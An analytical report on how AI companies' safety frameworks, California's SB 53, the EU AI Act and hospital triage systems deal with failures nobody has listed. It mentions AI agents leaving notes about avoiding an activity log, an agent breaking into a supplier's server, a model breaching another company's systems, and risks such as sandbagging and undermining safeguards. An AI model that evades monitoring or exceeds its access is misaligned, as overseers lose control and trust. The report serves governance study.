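An outcome-based trigger applies when harm reaches a set level, such as one death or $1 million in losses, whatever the cause. A type-based trigger applies when a listed kind of event occurs, such as an intrusion, even if it does no harm. Outcome-based triggers apply the idea of contracting on payoffs. California's law relies partly on such casualty and damage figures, and Larkfield's scale uses both kinds of trigger.

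| Event at Larkfield | One death or $1 million in losses | Listed type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes about avoiding the activity log | No response | No response |
| Agent enters a supplier's server and alters an invoice | No response unless the loss is large | Response if someone recognises the intrusion |
| Small tax errors cost 20,000 customers $6 million in total | Response if someone adds up the losses | No response |
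| Agent helps someone to make a biological weapon | Response after an attack | Response when someone discovers the help |

An outcome-based trigger needs no list of failure types, so it can catch a failure that nobody imagined, but only after the failure has done harm. This may be acceptable if the harm builds up slowly. A company that stops at the first $1 million in losses may prevent the next $100 million. If most of the harm happens at once, the trigger only starts an investigation. Lowering the threshold helps with gradual harm, but it would not have helped with the agents' notes, which had caused no losses.

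Hart's explanation of when rules work well supports basing a severity threshold on deaths. Lawmakers can forbid killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because almost no other fact about a killing outweighs the death. Financial losses are less decisive, since $1 million may be trivial to one customer and ruinous to another. Even a threshold based on deaths requires some judgement, because someone must decide whether the model caused the death.

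### Estimating how often the next failure will be new

A company with a long record of incidents can estimate how often the next one will be of a type it has not seen before. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, set out a method that he credited largely to Alan Turing. For animals, the chance that the next one caught belongs to a new species is approximately

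n₁/N

where N is the number of animals caught so far and n₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. Good also expected the method to apply to vocabulary, chess openings and accident proneness.

If Larkfield has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The reason is that if 201 incidents were written on cards and shuffled, the last card would show a new type only if no other card showed the same type. The chance of this is the number of types that appear once divided by 201. Larkfield has recorded only 200 incidents, but one more would make little difference to the estimate. At 6 per cent per incident, the chance of at least one new type in the next 20 incidents is about 71 per cent.

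Chance alone could easily have made the number of types seen once three or four higher or lower, which would move the estimate by nearly 2 percentage points. Guarantees that hold for any population are much weaker. The error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) depends on a quantity that is about 15 percentage points for 200 incidents and 95 per cent confidence.

A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a further sample will contain. If that sample is the same size as the first, the estimate is the number of types seen an odd number of times minus the number seen an even number of times. Suppose that, besides the 12 types seen once, Larkfield has seen five types twice, two types three times, and four common types 40, 43, 44 and 45 times. The formula predicts 16 − 7, or nine, new types in the next 200 incidents. *Rarity of Singletons Matters &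 Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate can become unstable when the further sample is larger than the first. For the next 400 incidents, the type seen 45 times would alone add 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, to the sum.

The estimate also depends on how Larkfield sorts its incidents. It is 100 per cent if every incident counts as its own type, and zero if they all count as "software fault". The same problem affects novelty estimates for language models' output. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), sorting by shared words counts paraphrases as separate types, which makes the output look more novel than it is.

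The estimate also includes failure types that are on Larkfield's scale but have not yet occurred, such as help with a biological weapon. To estimate how often a failure will fall outside the scale, the company would have to separately count the incidents that fit no tier. The formula also does not indicate how severe a new type will be.

The formula's most important assumption is that the source of incidents is stable. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the sample as repeated draws from one population, in which each type has a fixed but unknown probability. A new AI model changes the population. If Larkfield's old agent could not log in to servers, its 200 incidents contain almost no information about how often the new agent will break into them. People may also give the new agent different work. Larkfield also changes the source whenever it fixes a fault, because known types become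 rarer and a larger share of the remaining incidents will be of new types. Incidents may not be independent, since one bug can produce fifty identical reports in a day. Failures that nobody notices never enter the sample.

Software testing comes closer to meeting the assumption. A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs to try to make other software fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour a fuzzer uncovers as a new species. If testing has found no error so far, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that an undiscovered error remains within the fuzzer's search space. The method suits software testing because the tester controls the source of inputs and can keep the software unchanged, but the bound does not cover inputs the fuzzer would never generate.

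*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the estimate to an AI failure. It uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a model's training data to estimate how likely the model is to meet an item it has never seen. A model may well make something up when asked about a fact missing from its training, but this would be a new case of a familiar type of failure.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to deployed machine learning systems, measuring how much of a system's work involves situations that appear fewer than five times in its data. The share was about 95 per cent for wrist-worn sensors that recognise physical activities, and again for 275 hospital admissions. It includes only situations that appeared at least once, because Pal and colleagues computed it from the frequencies in their data, which give situations that never appeared a probability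 of zero. The figures also depend on how finely they divided the data. In one public dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity raised the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78, and also raised the share with too little data.

For an AI company, the estimate is probably most useful for comparing one model with the next. Larkfield could sort the first 100 incidents from each version of its agent by the same method and compare the share of types seen once. The sample sizes have to match because early incidents are nearly always of a new type. A much higher share for the new version would suggest that the old tiers fit it badly, although Larkfield would learn this only after 100 incidents.

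## What company frameworks and AI laws say about unlisted failures

Companies and lawmakers know that their lists of dangers are incomplete. They can require someone to search for missing dangers, let someone act on a danger that fits no category, or promise to revise the list later. A duty to search is the strictest option because someone has failed to meet it if nobody looks, while a promise to revise requires no action until the danger is plain. Readers can learn from the wording of a framework or law who has to act and on what evidence, but they need records of real decisions to learn whether those people acted.

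### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

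OpenAI's Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of risk and argue for adding them to the framework. It drew on outside research and on observed misuse of the company's models. Every month it reported to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the leaders appoint. Other teams could also propose changes. The panel assessed each proposal, the leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the panel for an urgent decision.

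OpenAI also gave unknown unknowns a row in its sample scorecard, with a rating of "low". It had defined every rating for the four named categories and sketched tests that might support each one, but it did neither for unknown unknowns. OpenAI could not deploy a model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards, so a "high" in this row might in principle have stopped a release. But nobody could have said what evidence would justify that rating or what safeguard would lower it. The monthly duty to look for unknown unknowns was probably more useful than the row.

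### Five tests for tracking a danger

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has neither the search nor the row. OpenAI now chooses what to follow through a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on outside experts. It tracks a capability most closely only if the risk passes five tests:

- it is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm
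- it is measurable, meaning that tests can closely follow the potential for that harm
- it is severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
- it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021
- it is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following

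Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. OpenAI defines Critical capabilities as those that risk creating a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework therefore allows for new kinds of threat, but only in areas it already lists.

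The "measurable" test keeps a danger off the tracked list if nobody can yet measure it, and only tracked capabilities have thresholds that can hold up a release. OpenAI has not ignored such dangers altogether. It put five capabilities into what it calls Research Categories:

- carrying out long attacks without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving and copying itself
- undermining safeguards
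- helping to create nuclear or radiological weapons

For these, OpenAI promises to study how harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

OpenAI's description of undermining safeguards includes deception and collusion with the models that oversee other models, so it would probably cover the agents that left one another notes about avoiding a customer's activity log. The listed response is to make sure that the safeguards hold up against the behaviour, but it applies only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area. Below that level, the discovery would lead to more research.

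A danger that nobody has thought of fails the "plausible" test first, because nobody can trace a path to harm from a capability they have not imagined. The "measurable" test mainly excludes dangers that people can describe but do not yet understand well. A good argument for excluding them is that staff could otherwise declare an untestable threshold crossed or not crossed as they please, and thresholds exist to limit that discretion. But when a model deliberately underperforms and OpenAI cannot get an accurate result, the company may assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. It could treat other unmeasured dangers the same way.

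### Persuasion and the criticism of the 2025 version

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list entirely (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It planned to address persuasion through usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and by investigating misuse.

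In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) found that only one of the five tests, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, could justify the change. He accepted the idea behind that test, since people can often deal with a harm after it begins. But a highly persuasive model might convince people not to undo what it had done, so a harm that seemed reversible could become permanent. The model might even convince its testers that it was not very persuasive.

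His broader objection was that the new framework dropped unknown unknowns. He argued that the 2023 version treated them as a threat before anyone had identified them, whereas the new version would be revised once they became known. This slightly overstates the difference, because the 2023 version also could not set specific safeguards until someone had identified the danger. The main loss was the requirement that a named team look for such dangers and report every month. The 2025 version requires a review at least once a year.

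Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI checks its safeguards against a list of ways harm could happen. To release a model with a High capability, the company must show that it has dealt with all "plausible known" routes to severe harm. He thought this could work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but would fail against a system more capable than the people writing the list. The argument is strongest for dangers that come from the model's own behaviour. It is weaker for terrorists using a chatbot, because they still need a laboratory and materials, and experts can list most of the steps.

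The 2025 version leaves room for judgement elsewhere. The Safety Advisory Group can request deeper tests, weigh evidence beyond the test scores and recommend changes. It can also consider a case urgently when a risk of severe harm develops fast, for example because researchers have changed their view of a model's safety. This is the closest the framework comes to a catch-all clause, since the risk does not have to belong to a tracked area. But the clause speeds up the decision without specifying what it must be, and the company's leaders can decide without the group.

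OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Having to announce the change publicly is a mild form of the penalty that the economic models require. The framework also replaced the yearly safety drills planned in 2023, in which staff would have practised responding to fast-moving emergencies, with continuous red-teaming.

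### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, after one of its models had also breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connected the decision to models that were nearing or had reached the framework's Critical thresholds.

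OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. When OpenAI announced it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework but gave neither text nor date. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. At the end of September, it said it was "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices, which may or may not be the same project. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards from training to release. The April 2025 version therefore seems to remain in force.

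That version has a gap even for a danger it lists. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework describes safeguards only for High. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It let some Astra work continue under stricter isolation from the internet and internal networks. An outsider with only the framework cannot tell whether these measures were enough, because the framework had not yet set the standard they should have met.

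One of the August measures deals with uncertainty more directly than the framework does. A monitoring system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unclear case therefore leads to a pause, whereas the scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested discarded by default any event that met no criterion. The rule still depends on the monitor flagging the event.

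### Anthropic's levels and the end of its unilateral pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any model that reached Level 3. It also said it would pause training if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

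Writing the list in stages was a way to deal with novelty, because Anthropic could define each level using what it had learned from earlier models. The policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments first, and it would make its case publicly as far as it could.

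The second version, in October 2024, gave more weight to specific capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic also committed to keeping a list of capabilities, including cyber operations, that might need stronger safeguards but had no clear threshold yet. Like OpenAI's Research Categories, the list covered dangers that people could name but not yet measure. Another clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

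In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It also said that some of the safeguards planned for higher levels, especially security against the most capable states, were probably beyond any one company, and that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

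Anthropic replaced the pause with a policy that separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. According to *TIME*, it would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy has since reached version 3.4.

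Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic in effect replied that regular public reports would keep up the pressure that thresholds had provided. The reports may well reveal a gradual rise that a single threshold would miss, but they do not oblige anyone to stop.

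The argument about competitors may be correct, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals take its customers and staff. But a company under commercial pressure would be expected to make this argument, and the original commitment was meant to protect decisions from that pressure. The difficulty of measurement is a separate and stronger reason for changing the policy, although it could equally have justified stopping whenever the tests were unclear.

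Anthropic's old pause depended on thresholds, so a failure outside them would not have triggered it. A report on overall risk can discuss a danger that has no threshold, so the change gives Anthropic more room to consider unlisted failures. However, Anthropic has also given up the strongest response to listed failures.

### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3 added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. These opposite decisions about the same danger suggest that whether a danger is listed depends heavily on the tests for inclusion.

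Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones. The extra levels can give a company earlier notice of progress in an area it already follows. They help less with a failure in an area that nobody has named, because that area has no level of either kind. The agents' notes could still fall outside every level, however many a company adds.

### California's four kinds of incident

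California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
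- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only deception of the developer can count before anyone has suffered harm.

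The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three listed things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

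Whether "foreseeable" excludes a failure that nobody predicted depends on how precisely someone had to foresee it. Suppose a model evades its developer's control by a method that no researcher had considered, and 60 people die. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. On that approach the incident would count, because loss of control was foreseeable even though the method was not. It would also count under the separate entry for loss of control, which does not use the word "foreseeable".

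The list of conduct probably excludes more failures. Suppose hospitals use a model to calculate doses, and an unknown flaw kills 60 patients in a day. The deaths exceed the threshold, but the developer would have no duty to report them as a critical safety incident, because the model has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. The "single incident" requirement also excludes losses that build up through thousands of separate errors.

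The word "foreseeable" matters more before an incident. Large developers must publish a framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they have no duty to assess a risk that nobody could have foreseen. A company that searches hard for new dangers may therefore take on more duties than one that does not. Courts can reduce the incentive not to search by asking what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, rather than what this developer foresaw.

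Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can also face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although that is little to a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, which gives some protection against an unannounced change in launch week.

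Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. Verification is still the weaker part. A year after the law passed, they concluded that California needed to strengthen the organisations that assess models, ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents, and develop a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the dangers had become real by then, as models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study is mainly advice on carrying out the law and does not measure its effects. One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

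### Europe's outcome test and its open list

The European Union's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office.

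This trigger depends on outcomes and does not list causes. A single death would count, so the hospital deaths would too. The agents' notes probably would not, unless they led to one of the four outcomes. The table compares the European definition with California's and with the harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI uses its figures for a different purpose, to decide which risks to track before release, but the gap in scale is still large.

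| | Harm to people | Financial harm | Does the cause have to be listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, for a capability threshold to apply |
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | No |

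The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using information about their own model, similar models and past incidents. They must then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic (roughly, those that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely). The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.

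Signatories must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which comes closer than any threshold to a duty to look for novel failures. The Act's definition of systemic risk helps too. It covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so an effect that has already happened cannot be excluded for being hard to foresee.

The Code sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. A breach can count under the Code even if nobody is injured, whereas in California the theft of weights counts only if it leads to injury.

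### How OpenAI combines the two sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as its published framework for California and its summary for the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI describes "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, then lists only the four categories that the Code makes compulsory. It may have considered others and rejected them, or recorded them privately, but the Code's open search has not visibly added any categories to the published list.

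The law put harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, back on the list a little over a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. But requiring a company to list a danger does not give it a way to measure that danger. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release.

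OpenAI's incident procedures are less restrictive than its categories. Its internal response plan covers more kinds of event than the law requires it to report, and an alert can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff first decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, and only then whether they must report it. An engineer therefore does not need to find a legal category before raising an alarm. OpenAI's framework does not include the plan's severity levels, so outsiders cannot tell how severe the agents' notes would be rated.

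To meet its European duties, OpenAI also commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A new kind of failure could meet this standard even if it resembled nothing OpenAI had named, but OpenAI's own staff would have to decide that the case no longer held.

### Published ratings of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The search for unknown risks was among the weakest areas, and almost no company had a systematic process for it. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

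These scores depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, and a company may do more in practice than it publishes. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework. But the low score for unknown risks fits the wording of the frameworks. OpenAI had removed its explicit search for such risks eight months earlier, and the other two companies put most of their detail into named capabilities.

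A good score would not prove that anyone was searching for unlisted failures. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The 2023 framework required that team to look for unknown unknowns every month. The 2025 version does not assign the search to anyone, so OpenAI could have kept or disbanded the team without breaching any duty to search.

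## Medical triage: how accurate fixed tiers are, and when human overrides help

A framework can specify how engineers should raise an unlisted danger, but AI companies' records are too short to show how often engineers who do so are right. Hospitals have sorted patients into fixed tiers for decades and usually learn within days how ill each patient was, so researchers can count the errors. Many hospitals also have a catch-all clause that lets staff, and now families, call in urgent help for a patient who meets none of the numerical criteria.

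### Five levels and four questions

The Emergency Severity Index sorts patients who arrive at an emergency department into five levels, from Level 1, the most urgent, to Level 5. More than 70 per cent of American emergency departments have used it, according to Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. A triage nurse works through up to four questions:

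1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube? If so, the patient goes in Level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or drowsy, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient goes in Level 2.
3. How many types of resource will the patient need? A patient who needs none goes in Level 5, and one who needs a single type goes in Level 4.
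4. If the patient needs two or more types, are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, this means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92 per cent. If so, the nurse considers Level 2. Otherwise the patient goes in Level 3.

A resource is a test or treatment such as a scan, laboratory work or fluids through a drip. Several blood tests count as one resource, and tablets do not count. Someone with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray goes in Level 4. Someone with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan goes in Level 3, or perhaps Level 2 if their heart rate is 120.

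The index fixes the levels and the order of the questions. Only the last question has numerical limits for vital signs, and even there the nurse may decide not to move the patient to a more urgent level. None of the questions requires a diagnosis, so a nurse can assign a level to a patient whose illness nobody has seen before. A developer in California, by contrast, has to match a catastrophic risk to a listed type of conduct.

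This openness makes nurses less consistent. Researchers measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* gives kappas of 0.46 to 0.91 for the index, which is moderate to almost complete agreement.

### Errors in 5.3 million visits

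Sax and colleagues studied 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses first agreed on criteria for identifying patients assigned to the wrong triage level. For example, a Level 3 patient who went on to need a ventilation mask counted as under-triaged, and a Level 2 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. A computer then applied these criteria to every visit. The team checked 200 records by hand and agreed with the computer 96 per cent of the time.

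By these definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2 per cent of visits. They over-triaged 28.9 per cent of visits and under-triaged 3.3 per cent.

The under-triage figure is low partly because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses put only 65.9 per cent in Level 1 or 2, which is the index's sensitivity. The other third went in Level 3 or below, including people with septic shock in Level 3 and people with strokes in Level 4. An AI company could misread its own records in the same way, because it may sort 97 per cent of all incidents safely and still miss a third of the serious ones.

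Strokes and septic shock are known conditions that emergency nurses train to look for, and the index has a level for them. These errors resemble that of the Larkfield engineer, who filed an intrusion as a wrong invoice. Severe cases often look ordinary at first, and a triage nurse has little time and information.

Among Level 3 patients who later needed one of the more important emergency drugs, about half needed concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients took insulin or a sulfonylurea, drugs that lower blood sugar. After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that people on these drugs had a 30 per cent higher risk of under-triage. They suggest that automatically flagging such patients could help. In this case, adding a rule to the fixed scale could reduce its errors, and the hospital can write that rule because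 it knows what happened to earlier patients.

Human judgement also had problems. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals. Black patients had an 18.5 per cent higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for age, vital signs, medical history and other factors. Each nurse's reasoning cannot be determined from the records, but this disparity is a reason to be cautious about leaving more of the decision to individual discretion.

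The study judged nurses' decisions with hindsight. If a patient with alarming chest pain turned out to be well, it counted Level 2 as over-triage, even though that level may have been right given what the nurse knew. Some patients also got worse after triage in ways nobody could have predicted. And because doctors may order more tests for patients in urgent levels, the level can help cause the treatment that later makes it look correct. The share of decisions that were unreasonable when nurses made them is therefore probably smaller than a third. The figures also apply only to version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

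Other triage systems can perform worse at the bottom of the scale. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a study that compared the share of patients in the least urgent category who died in hospital under three systems. It was 0.8 per cent for the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3 per cent for the Manchester Triage System and 12.4 per cent for the Netherlands Triage Standard. The systems may put different kinds of patient in that category, so the gap does not measure accuracy alone. But it shows that "least urgent" can mean very different things on two scales, which matters when a regulator compares companies that each wrote their own scales.

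The last nine months of the Californian data fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under-triage rose from 3.3 per cent in 2019 to 3.5 per cent in 2020, while over-triage fell from 28.7 to 25.7 per cent. The new disease did not visibly disrupt the index as a whole, possibly because nurses were estimating what patients would need, and a patient struggling to breathe needs oxygen whatever the cause. But far fewer people came to emergency departments that year, and the mix of patients changed. Sax and colleagues could not separate these changes from the effect of the disease, and they did not report figures for COVID-19 patients alone.

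### An organ-failure score meets a new disease

Other hospital plans relied more heavily on what doctors knew about older diseases. Many American plans for severe ventilator shortages, some written before the COVID-19 pandemic, used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to rank patients. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a European working group developed the score in 1994 to describe organ failure in intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later began using it to predict death. A survey of 26 ventilator policies for COVID-19 found that 20 relied on it.

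Doctors give each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system, and kidneys) 0 to 4 points, using the worst readings from the previous 24 hours. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total is supposed to mean a higher chance of death.

Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, tested this on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed mechanical ventilation. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. SOFA's AUC was 0.59. Age alone predicted deaths better, with an AUC of 0.66, but still not well.

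Larger data sets gave the same ranking. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* covers 15,112 patients from 86 American centres. The score measured before intubation again predicted death poorly, and age predicted it better.

The same paper cites Raschke and colleagues' explanation that critically ill patients with COVID-19 mostly had severe failure of a single organ system, the lungs. The score adds up damage across six organ systems, so a patient with failing lungs and no other problem gets only 4 points, while a patient with slight trouble in all six gets 6 and ranks as more likely to die. That may be reasonable for sepsis, which tends to damage several organs, but it fits a lung disease badly. Other researchers, however, found damage to other organs in COVID-19 and question whether SOFA's cut-offs measure it properly.

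Some studies found that the SOFA score predicted death well. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* covered 320 patients at one American hospital and reported an AUC of 0.883. Everyone with a score below 2 survived, and everyone above 11 died. But only 111 of these patients were put on ventilators, so the group included many who were less ill. Telling mild cases from grave ones is easier than ranking grave cases against each other, and hospitals rationing ventilators have to rank patients who all need one. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, where every patient needed some form of ventilation, the first score had an AUC of only 0.57. The average score over the whole stay had an AUC of 0.77, but a hospital doesn't have that average when it decides who gets a ventilator.

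Novelty may not explain all of the failure, because even in sepsis the score on admission predicted death well in some studies and only moderately in others. Hospitals could not simply have switched to ranking patients by age, because that raises serious fairness objections and because the patients most likely to die are not always the ones a ventilator would help least.

The ventilator plans covered COVID-19 patients because they applied to anyone who needed a ventilator. Doctors could calculate a SOFA score for every patient, but they could not tell from the score how well it predicted death. Like the engineer who corrected the invoice, a doctor whose patient scored 4 would have had little reason to look for a catch-all clause. The weakness became clear only when researchers compared scores with deaths, which takes time and data on many deaths.

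### "Worried" as a reason to call

Many hospitals have an emergency team for patients who are getting worse on ordinary wards. Ward staff usually call the team when a patient meets numerical criteria. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports the MERIT trial, where these criteria included a heart rate below 40 or above 140 and a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call about any patient who met none of the criteria but seriously worried them. Nuclear and international health rules have similar catch-all clauses.

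The trial randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce the teams and criteria and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, hospitals with the system made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the system and 5.86 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

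This result is disappointing for anyone who expects a route for raising concerns to be enough, but there are several possible reasons for it. Staff often failed to call the team for patients who clearly met the criteria, six months may have been too short to change their habits, and results improved in both groups of hospitals during the trial. The trial also tested the team, the training and all the criteria together, so we cannot isolate the effect of the "worried" criterion.

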